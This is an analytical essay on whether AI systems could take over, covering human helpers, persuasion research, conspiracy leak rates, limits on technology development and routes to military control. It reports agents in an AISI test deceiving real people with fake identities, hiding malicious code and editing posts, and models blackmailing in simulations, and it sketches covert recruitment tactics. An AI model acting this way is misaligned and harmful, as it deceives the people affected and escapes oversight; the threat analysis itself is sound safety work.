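In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

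In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files to strangers, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected a trick opened the code in a sealed environment, where it could do no damage.

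AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that these were real people. The agent was trying to complete its assignment, much like the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month.

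Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It came up with the idea of getting a human's help under a false name, and it researched whom to approach. The attempt failed because particular people were careful, and AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases. An agent can also approach a hundred projects as easily as one, and it needs only one tired reviewer to miss the deception.

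The agents that took over the German wiki DseWiki had also posed as a person. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes investigators who found that the agents had copied an administrator's username, replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

### Talking people round

A deceived maintainer only has to approve a piece of code, whereas someone who knowingly helps an AI against other people has to be willing to do so. An AI would often have to persuade them through conversation. The experiments on AI persuasion are about politics rather than betrayal, but they give some idea of how much conversation can influence people.

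In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by about 8 percentage points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11. Among people recontacted a month after talking with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point. This counts against the idea that an AI could become far more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to each person, at least with 2025 models and conversations of about nine minutes.

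In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked with models that tried to get them to sign a real petition. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The techniques that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for helpers would probably do better to search for sympathisers than to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a few minutes and carries almost no risk, so the result is weak evidence of whether anyone would give an AI the password to a weapons system.

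Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then had it covertly argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation at the end, with a different group, shifted it by 21 points. The stealth effect was small partly because 40% of that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot raised the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage it.

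For an AI that wants knowing helpers, asking openly works far better than hinting, but it gives the other person something to report. If the AI asked a million people outright and one in 10,000 agreed, it would gain 100 helpers, but 999,900 others would have heard the request and refused. It would do better to start with harmless favours and reveal more only to people who had gone along so far, as human recruiters of spies do. None of these studies tested that method or asked anyone to break the law.

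### Attachment, threats and belief

Many people become fond of chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. In a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, although the loneliness may have come first. In an extreme case, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen. He had come up with the plan himself, but a chatbot "girlfriend" encouraged it during an exchange of thousands of messages. None of this shows an attached user making a sacrifice because the AI needed it, but the GPT-4o protest comes fairly close to people acting to keep a particular AI running.

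The evidence on threats comes mostly from simulations. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Nobody appears to have documented an AI coercing a real person into working for it. Threatening people gives them a reason to go to the police that bribing them does not.

Some people believe that AI should succeed humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued publicly that people should prepare for a succession to AI and not fear it. Holding that view is very different from helping an AI seize power, and no one is known to have done so because of it. But such people would be disproportionately useful to an AI seeking help, because some of them work in AI and would not need to be paid or promised anything.

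There is no documented case of an AI secretly using a political or military leader, but local rulers have made a similar mistake by allying with powerful foreigners who were using them. Leaders could supply more than any other kind of collaborator because they already have authority, money and armed forces. They would also believe that they were the ones giving the orders.

### The official who trusted the advice

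A turncoat adviser helps an AI knowingly, but it isn't always obvious who counts as a helper. Suppose a deputy minister asks an AI which firm should run the control software for the country's power stations. The AI recommends a firm that it secretly controls and gives reasons that look good, and she signs the contract without knowing that she is helping the AI.

She has given the AI more than most turncoats could, but she isn't a turncoat, because she thought she was serving the public. She belongs with the leaders who feel they are in charge.

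Suppose an auditor sends her evidence that the software lets the AI take control of the power stations. She is at worst careless if she reads it and sincerely thinks the auditor is wrong. But if she believes it and suppresses the report because the scandal would end her career, she becomes a turncoat, even though she has no sympathy for the AI and may not know of any larger plan. That seems like the right place to draw the line. An AI would have little reason to explain the whole plan to her, so a definition that required her to know it would exclude almost everyone.

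A leader who uses AI to mount a coup is harder to classify, because he knows he is acting against his fellow citizens but is wrong about who will end up with the power.

People who knowingly help an AI and people who help it in good faith call for different precautions. Prison sentences and rewards for informers can influence somebody who is making a choice, but they can't help the official who signs in good faith. She needs a second opinion from a person or system that the first AI can't influence. A second opinion from an AI that is colluding with the first would leave her no better off.

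### Why believe the promise?

An AI could offer a human collaborator money now, or wealth and safety after it takes control. The second offer has the same weakness as a bargain between AI systems, because nobody could force the winner to keep its promise. The collaborator would also have to trust a system that he knows is deceiving nearly everyone else.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that the takeover succeeds, *k* the chance that the AI then keeps its word, *R* the value of the reward to the helper and *C* the cost of being on the losing side, such as a long prison sentence. If a betrayed helper ends up no worse off than everybody else, helping pays only when

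*s* × *k* × *R* > (1 − *s*) × *C*.

If a helper sees a 30% chance of success and a 50% chance that the AI keeps its word, the reward has to be worth more than about 4.7 times as much to them as avoiding punishment. If success looks 90% likely, the reward can be worth less than a quarter as much as avoiding punishment. Recruiting would therefore be hardest at the beginning, when an AI without robots or territory needs people most, and would get easier as others began to think it would win.

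AI systems could get round this problem by paying in advance. A worker who receives $5,000 for each delivery doesn't have to believe anything about the future. This works well for small jobs but less well for recruiting a general, who has more to lose than most bribes could cover and would attract attention if he suddenly became rich.

Another reply is that an AI in control of the world's economy could make one person very rich for a tiny fraction of what it owned, so even a faint preference for honesty might be enough to make it keep its promise. But the turncoat can't see whether the AI has that preference, because an AI that meant to betray him would make the same offer and keep the same small promises along the way. Safety testers face the same problem in Bostrom's treacherous turn. A reputation for fair dealing doesn't settle the question either, since the AI needs one only while it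 still has people or other AI systems to win over.

People resisting the AI can make offers too, and theirs are easier to believe. If a government promises immunity and a large reward for reporting an AI's approach, courts can enforce the promise, and breaking it would discourage other informers. The difficulty of trusting an AI's promises is therefore probably a serious obstacle to recruiting cautious people in senior positions. It is much less of an obstacle to recruiting believers, people acting from fear or affection, or anyone who is paid by the job.

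### How long a secret lasts

Every knowing helper is also somebody who might talk. David Robert Grimes, an Oxford physicist, tried to put numbers on this in order to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance *L* that a conspiracy has come to light after *t* years as

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]),

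where *N* is the number of people who know and *p* is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks within a year. Grimes treats it as a steady rate of leaks, and the rest of the formula turns that rate into the chance of at least one leak by year *t*.

He estimated *p* from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest figure, about 4 in a million, comes from PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. The highest, about 245 in a million, comes from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The third case, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives a figure close to the lowest. Over five years, the formula yields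 these chances of exposure:

| People who know | At the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The gap between the columns shows how much the answer depends on *p*. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three cases are conspiracies that failed, and nobody can count the ones that are still secret. This would make *p* too high. But Grimes also counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, when the true number was surely much smaller, and this makes *p* too low. He did this deliberately, to give the conspirators every advantage. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the rate is absurdly low given how much people gossip. There is no way of knowing which of the two errors is bigger.

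Robbins also noticed a mistake in the calculus. When the number of conspirators changed over time, the original formula treated the latest number as if it had applied from the first day, so the calculated chance of exposure could fall as members died. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* and used the new version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The mistake didn't affect his original conclusions, which assumed constant numbers, but it matters for an AI that would recruit people over time. If the number of people involved grew steadily from zero to 10,000 over five years, the corrected formula gives about a 10% chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate, compared with 18% from the original. In both versions, the part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within a year never rises above 63%, however many people know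 the secret.

A more basic objection is that a leak may not expose a plot. Hagen recalls that in 2006 an AT&T technician described the National Security Agency's access to the company's data, and that two agency employees raised the alarm before Snowden did. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. Hagen adds that many plots need secrecy only until they succeed. An AI that worked quickly might need only months. If 1,000 people knew, even the highest leak rate would give only about a 10% chance of exposure in six months.

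But Grimes's formula covers only leaks from inside, and leaves out plots discovered by investigators, by auditors or by luck. AI systems also tend to leave more evidence than people talking in private, since companies can log what their models write. A credible report might also be easier to act on than most, because the company running a suspect system can stop it and search those logs, at least while the company still controls the machines.

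### Helpers who have nothing to leak

Unwitting helpers avoid much of this. They need to believe only that they will be paid, and if the AI cheats them it looks like ordinary fraud. They also don't count towards *N*, which can greatly delay exposure. Grimes imagines a conspiracy to hide the dangers of vaccines in which the plotters could be the staff of two public health bodies, about 22,000 people. The University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* explains that this assumes everyone else who makes, distributes or gives vaccines is a dupe. The chance of exposure then passes 95% only after about 35 years. If the drug companies' staff also know, the number of plotters rises to 736,000 and the time falls to about three years.

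An AI could in principle have only a few dozen knowing helpers and hire everyone else through front companies. But people who know nothing can still become suspicious, as the open-source maintainer did. One of the people Luna hired was wary from the start because he had heard of AI scams. Splitting a job into innocent-looking pieces lowers the risk that any one worker will guess its purpose, but it leaves more payments, deliveries and contracts for an investigator to connect.

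Secrecy also makes the help worse. The café's staff could stop their manager from trying to cook eggs in the wrong oven because they knew what a café was for. A technician who assembles part of a device but has a false idea of its purpose can't tell the AI that the design won't work. The AI has to supply the understanding it is hiding, even though it needed people partly for their unwritten expertise.

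Unwitting help lasts only until the helpers learn what they are helping with. A driver who thinks he is delivering farm equipment will probably stop when he sees on the news what it was for. If the AI still needs drivers then, it will have to threaten them, replace them with machines, or find people who will do the work knowing its purpose.

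## Whether they could develop powerful technology

People can carry, build and sign things for AI systems, but the third premise also requires a technology that would make this help decisive. A technology counts as powerful here, however advanced it is, if having it would greatly change who could defeat or coerce whom. A new space telescope may take more ingenuity than a new weapon without changing the balance of power. A way of breaking the codes that protect computer networks could let its owner read an army's messages or forge its orders. An engineered disease could leave a country too sick to defend itself. Robots that build more robots could replace the workers and soldiers whose cooperation an AI would otherwise need.

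The effect of a new technology also depends on what others have. A code-breaking method gives much less advantage if a rival developer finds it a week later, or if the defenders have already changed their codes.

New technology usually goes through four stages. Discovery shows that something is possible, and design turns the idea into a specific plan. Testing shows whether the plan works, and manufacture produces enough of the thing to matter. The later stages can be by far the largest. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, spent most of its money on industrial plants. Even a physicist who understood the whole theory in 1939 would have needed those plants to build a bomb.

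Software is different because it can go through all four stages inside a computer and costs almost nothing to copy. AI systems could also avoid most of this work by taking over weapons that armies already have.

### What AI contributes to discovery

AI's most impressive discoveries so far are in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, computers almost certainly can't do even slightly better than the standard approximations in a reasonable time. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the AI invented a completely new construction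 for the proof. This is evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people have already written.

Mathematical advances can affect the balance of power when they weaken cryptography, which protects secrets with problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected systems in use.

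On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government before making the announcement. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to those.

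Switching takes time, though. Both companies had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are aiming for the first half of 2027 instead. If well-funded companies with advance warning need months, an AI that found such a weakness and told nobody might be able to exploit it for years, provided nobody else found it. Two companies made discoveries of this kind at around the same time, so a secret like this may not last.

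The statement doesn't make clear how much of the work was done by the models rather than the researchers. It also concerns a field that suits AI unusually well, because some results are easy to check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem states what was intended. Green notes that many of the recent mathematical results were also machine-checkable. An AI working on such a problem can try thousands of ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. Ideas for a new engine or drug have to be tested by experiment, so bad ones usually take longer to rule out.

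AI is less reliable at ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best model still falls short on more than half the projects. Developing a technology involves a lot of work like this, with vague instructions, many parts that have to fit together, and no automatic way to tell whether the result is good enough.

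AI progress might matter most in AI research itself, since better AI would help with everything else. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The figure doesn't mean that Claude was responsible for 26% of the progress, because some projects matter far more than others. Even so, it suggests that Claude's role in the research grew quickly over those six months.

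### The disputed enzyme

A biological discovery that Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026 shows most clearly how hard it is to divide credit between AI and people. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that Claude had found the system "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system, which they first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

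*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team gave Claude a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running on the Mythos 5 model then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents examined about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

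An agent made the discovery during a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting what it had found. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the Anthropic team's own paper, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that the result is important because of how the agent noticed the pattern. Conventional software sorts DNA by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses oddities they didn't think of. Human experts notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

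Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), his team had studied the same system for four years, using Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, but had not published its results. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that he kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation on a private Claude account and told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

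Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to records of it. Outsiders can't yet settle the matter because they can't compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's.

Even if Mestre's research played no part, people had shaped the search before it began by choosing the database and the enzyme family, which had already given biologists useful tools. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said these AI systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

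An AI that has learned from thousands of biologists keeps that knowledge when it works against people's wishes, so it makes little difference to a takeover whether an idea originally came from Copenhagen. But the AI would lose the experts who choose a promising question, recognise the one good report out of 19 and know which experiment to do next. If these experts contributed a lot, AI systems working in secret would do much worse than the same systems do at Anthropic, unless they found expert helpers of their own.

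The enzyme has also barely moved past the first of the four stages. Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

### Experiments take time

AI has made more progress in protein design. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing one from scratch has historically taken engineers months per target. Two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, and outside laboratories made and tested them. The models produced at least one working design for 14 of the targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When the models worked on all the targets in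 one session, 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of the other's worked. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for the field. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

Suppose a project takes 12 weeks of design and 3 weeks of laboratory testing. An AI that produced the designs instantly would cut the project from 15 weeks to 3, making it five times faster. A far more intelligent AI would do no better, because testing would still take 3 weeks.

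Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning about computers with many processors. If a fraction *f* of a project's time is fixed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

As *k* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*f*. If one fifth of the time is fixed, unlimited thinking speed therefore makes the project at most five times faster. Amodei's "powerful AI" would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which gives these results:

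| Share of time that is fixed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One fifth | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| One twentieth | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If faster thinking can't shorten one fifth of a project's original time, increasing an AI's thinking speed from 10 to 100 times human speed only raises the project's pace from 3.6 to 4.8 times the original. Cutting that fixed share to one twentieth would help far more, so an AI that already thought quickly would gain more from a better laboratory than from thinking even faster.

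Several things can determine how long it takes to develop and produce a technology. Some processes, such as cell division, run at their own pace, and the only sure way to find out whether an engine lasts a thousand hours is to run it for a thousand hours. Equipment can be scarce. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and its customers have to wait for them. A machine with a thousand parts can't leave the factory if one supplier is late, and building the factory may take longer than all the earlier work.

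This reasoning applies to one project at a time, so it supports only limited conclusions about technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their main reason is the quantity of research AI could do. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI systems could start a great many new projects, even if none finished much sooner. This could be enough for a takeover, since the systems might need only one project to produce something decisive.

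To illustrate how fast technology could advance, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. About 200 days would then have separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic test. But this thought experiment speeds up the construction of the plants that produced the bomb material as well as the physics, and faster thinking alone would not do that. They expect progress to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive or slow, as in particle physics and drug development.

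### Shrinking the fixed share

The natural reply to Amdahl's law is that the fixed share of the work can shrink. Human researchers do many experiments because they can't predict the results, and a better theory would let them skip some. MIRI's scientists argue that people are far from the best possible at science because evolution did not shape human brains for it. They cite protein structure prediction as a field where AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before overtaking them. Biologists used to spend months or years in the laboratory working out the shape of a single protein, and a computer can now often predict it in minutes.

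Engineers can test a design in simulation before testing it physically, as they do when they crash simulated cars before a real one. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge that goes into it, so it is likely to be least accurate for the unfamiliar devices that would give an AI the biggest advantage.

Running experiments in parallel makes up for some of this ignorance. About three quarters of Claude's binder designs failed. But if each design has an independent one-in-four chance of working, a laboratory that tests ten at once has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works, in the time one test takes. The laboratory needs enough equipment to run all ten tests. Parallel testing also helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, as when engineers need to see how one version of an engine broke before they can improve the next.

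An AI trying to take control might also skip steps that people insist on. Drug companies spend years on trials and approvals to make sure medicines are safe, but an AI making a weapon would not care about its victims' safety. But it might have only one chance to use the weapon. Using an untested weapon would lower the chance of success in Carlsmith's inequality, so the AI would have strong reasons to test more carefully than a company that can recall a faulty product and try again.

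Secrecy makes testing harder. A weapons trial can require land, staff and equipment, and larger trials are difficult to hide from satellites and neighbours, whereas a simulation leaves few traces outside the computers that run it. The AI would also have to avoid the best laboratories or use them under false pretences. The fixed share could well be larger for a project that people would stop if they understood it than for the same project done openly.

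### Inexperienced people in the laboratory

The most relevant experiment on human help in the laboratory tested how much AI could help people with almost no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 beginners in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks related to producing viruses, with no instructions on how to do them.

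Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything. People with AI had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before getting stuck. The researchers pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

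These models had outscored experts on written biology tests, and the developers' usual safety filters were off. Several things seem to have reduced the benefit. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most detailed analysis, and beginners couldn't tell. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique.

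The trial is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 model did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months. It can't rule out a useful benefit even from those models. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. Forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI to finish, and 12% of those without.

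It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes, and one that watched through a camera could correct a beginner's technique in real time. Neither improvement is certain to be enough. Better written answers, for example, might not help someone with an unsteady hand. Only another trial, with current models and more people, would show how much has changed.

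Unlike a beginner, a trained biologist already has the manual skills, can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other researchers have found that AI speeds up trained scientists. A single adviser with laboratory experience who sided with an AI might therefore be more useful to it than dozens of willing beginners. But an expert is also more likely to realise what the work is for. The trial also left out some of the harder parts of a real project, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the separate tasks.

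### Robots and factories

Robots could eventually remove the need for people to do physical work. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to order materials, direct experiments and control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and perhaps to design robots for its own use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the explosion in research to lead to explosive industrial growth.

The argument for rapid growth is that robots can help to make robots. If 10,000 robots and their factories doubled in number every year, there would be more than 10 million robots after ten years. If doubling took three months, they would reach the same number in two and a half years. Human workers take about two decades to grow up and train, but a robot would be ready as soon as it left the factory, with skills copied from other robots. AI could also do as much engineering work as the factories needed.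 Companies could start by converting existing plants, as American car makers did to build aircraft during the Second World War.

How quickly robots could double their output depends on whichever input is slowest to expand. If robots could make every part of a new robot except its chips, output could rise quickly until the spare chips ran out, and then grow no faster than the chip supply. New chip factories usually take several years to build and rely on other companies for specialised machines and very pure materials, and those companies would have to expand too. Mines and power stations are also slow to build. Robots could take over this work one piece at a time, but until they had taken over nearly all of it, people would control some steps and could refuse to do them.

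The early doublings also add the fewest robots. If an AI started with 10,000 robots and doubled that number every year, it would have only 80,000 after three years, too few to match a large country's workforce or army. An AI that had to build its own industry in secret would be at its weakest for years, while having to hide large factories and power supplies.

AI systems might not have to hide anything, because companies and governments might build robots openly for profit, as businesses do with AI systems in Karnofsky's story. AI systems would probably design the robots, run the factories and write the robots' software. People would own the robots and could limit how many any one AI controlled, or keep separate controls for shutting them down, if they did so before people depended on the robots for food and electricity.

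## Whether capability could be turned into lasting control

Even with willing helpers and a powerful new weapon, AI systems could still control very little. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The fourth premise of the takeover argument requires AI systems to gain this kind of power over most of what matters for humanity's future, and keep it.

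### Disruption, deterrence, conquest and rule

An AI that could shut down a country's networks would not necessarily be able to run the country, because disruption, deterrence, conquest and rule require different things.

| | What it achieves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Other people's systems stop working | A way in, such as a software flaw that defenders haven't fixed |
| Deterrence | Opponents choose not to act | A threat they believe and can't remove by striking first, and some reason to think that obeying will spare them |
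| Conquest | Opponents can no longer fight | Forces that can win, resupply and stay |
| Rule | The ruler keeps getting what it needs | People or machines that provide power, repairs and policing every day |

Disruption usually takes the least effort. It also wears off the fastest, because engineers repair the damage and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. It can also hurt the attacker. An AI that shut down the electricity grid would cut power to its own data centres. Most of them have diesel generators, but a 100-megawatt site would burn roughly 27,000 litres an hour, or about 20 tanker loads a day, and the AI would need people to deliver the fuel. It could leave its own part of the grid running, but that would show the authorities where to look.

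Destroying things is also far from enough to conquer a country. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) describes the war on Iran as another failure of strategic air power, which tries to decide a war by bombing from a distance, even though the Americans had AI to help them. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI attempting a takeover might accept far more destruction than an elected government would. But it would still face the problem that bombing people does not make them cooperate.

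How much cooperation an AI would need depends on how much of the economy machines already run. A human government needs most of its population to keep working, but an AI whose robots could run the power stations, mines and chip factories would only need people not to interfere. In a less automated world, killing or imprisoning everyone, as in Karnofsky's strict definition of defeat, would remove the AI's opponents but also the people who know how to repair electrical transformers and other essential equipment. The AI's chips and cooling pumps would then wear out with nobody to replace them.

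An AI that got past this stage might hold on to power longer than any human ruler has, because it would not grow old and could keep copies of itself in many places. Human dictatorships often break down when the dictator dies and his deputies fight over the succession. But a coalition of AI systems with different goals might still break down over how to divide what it had won.

### What control of the internet would be worth

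Two months after a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that take orders from an attacker. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow further if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

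Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists how realistic it was that AI agents could take over the internet, and they disagreed. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said a persistent swarm of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Some of the necessary tools exist. With help from AI models, researchers at a company called Calif built a worm for the messaging app WeChat. It could take over an account and pass itself on to the owner's contacts, and nobody had to click on anything.

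Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out that a swarm of AI agents has a weakness ordinary botnets don't. A conventional botnet can run on hijacked devices at almost no cost, while a swarm needs AI models and a great deal of computing power. If the agents rely on a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. Openly available models avoid that problem, but somebody still has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A swarm might get around this constraint by stealing money or computing time, though a data centre's operators would have a good chance of noticing unauthorised work on their machines.

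Even if Amodei's swarm succeeded, it would be far from having hard power. Damage of $500 billion would be less than 0.5% of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion. Governments survive disasters on that scale, such as very costly earthquakes. The swarm could threaten further damage, such as switching off hospitals, and some governments might give in for a while. But they could also disconnect important systems and run them by hand, at great cost, while engineers dealt with the swarm.

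Control of the internet would be more useful to AI systems as a means of gaining other kinds of power. It could give them money to pay helpers, private messages to blackmail officials with, and a way to confuse anyone trying to organise a response. To turn these advantages into control, they would still have to overcome or win over the people with weapons.

### Three routes past the armed forces

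Steckler describes three ways in which AI systems might do that, and thinks they would need some combination of them.

AI systems could take over existing arsenals. In the most common version of this scenario, a military has already handed control of its drones and other systems to AI, which then turns them against it. AI systems could also build their own arsenal, using autonomous factories, hijacked automated ones, or people persuaded to do the work. Or they could stop militaries from fighting, by persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as America's nuclear weapons, that resistance seemed too risky.

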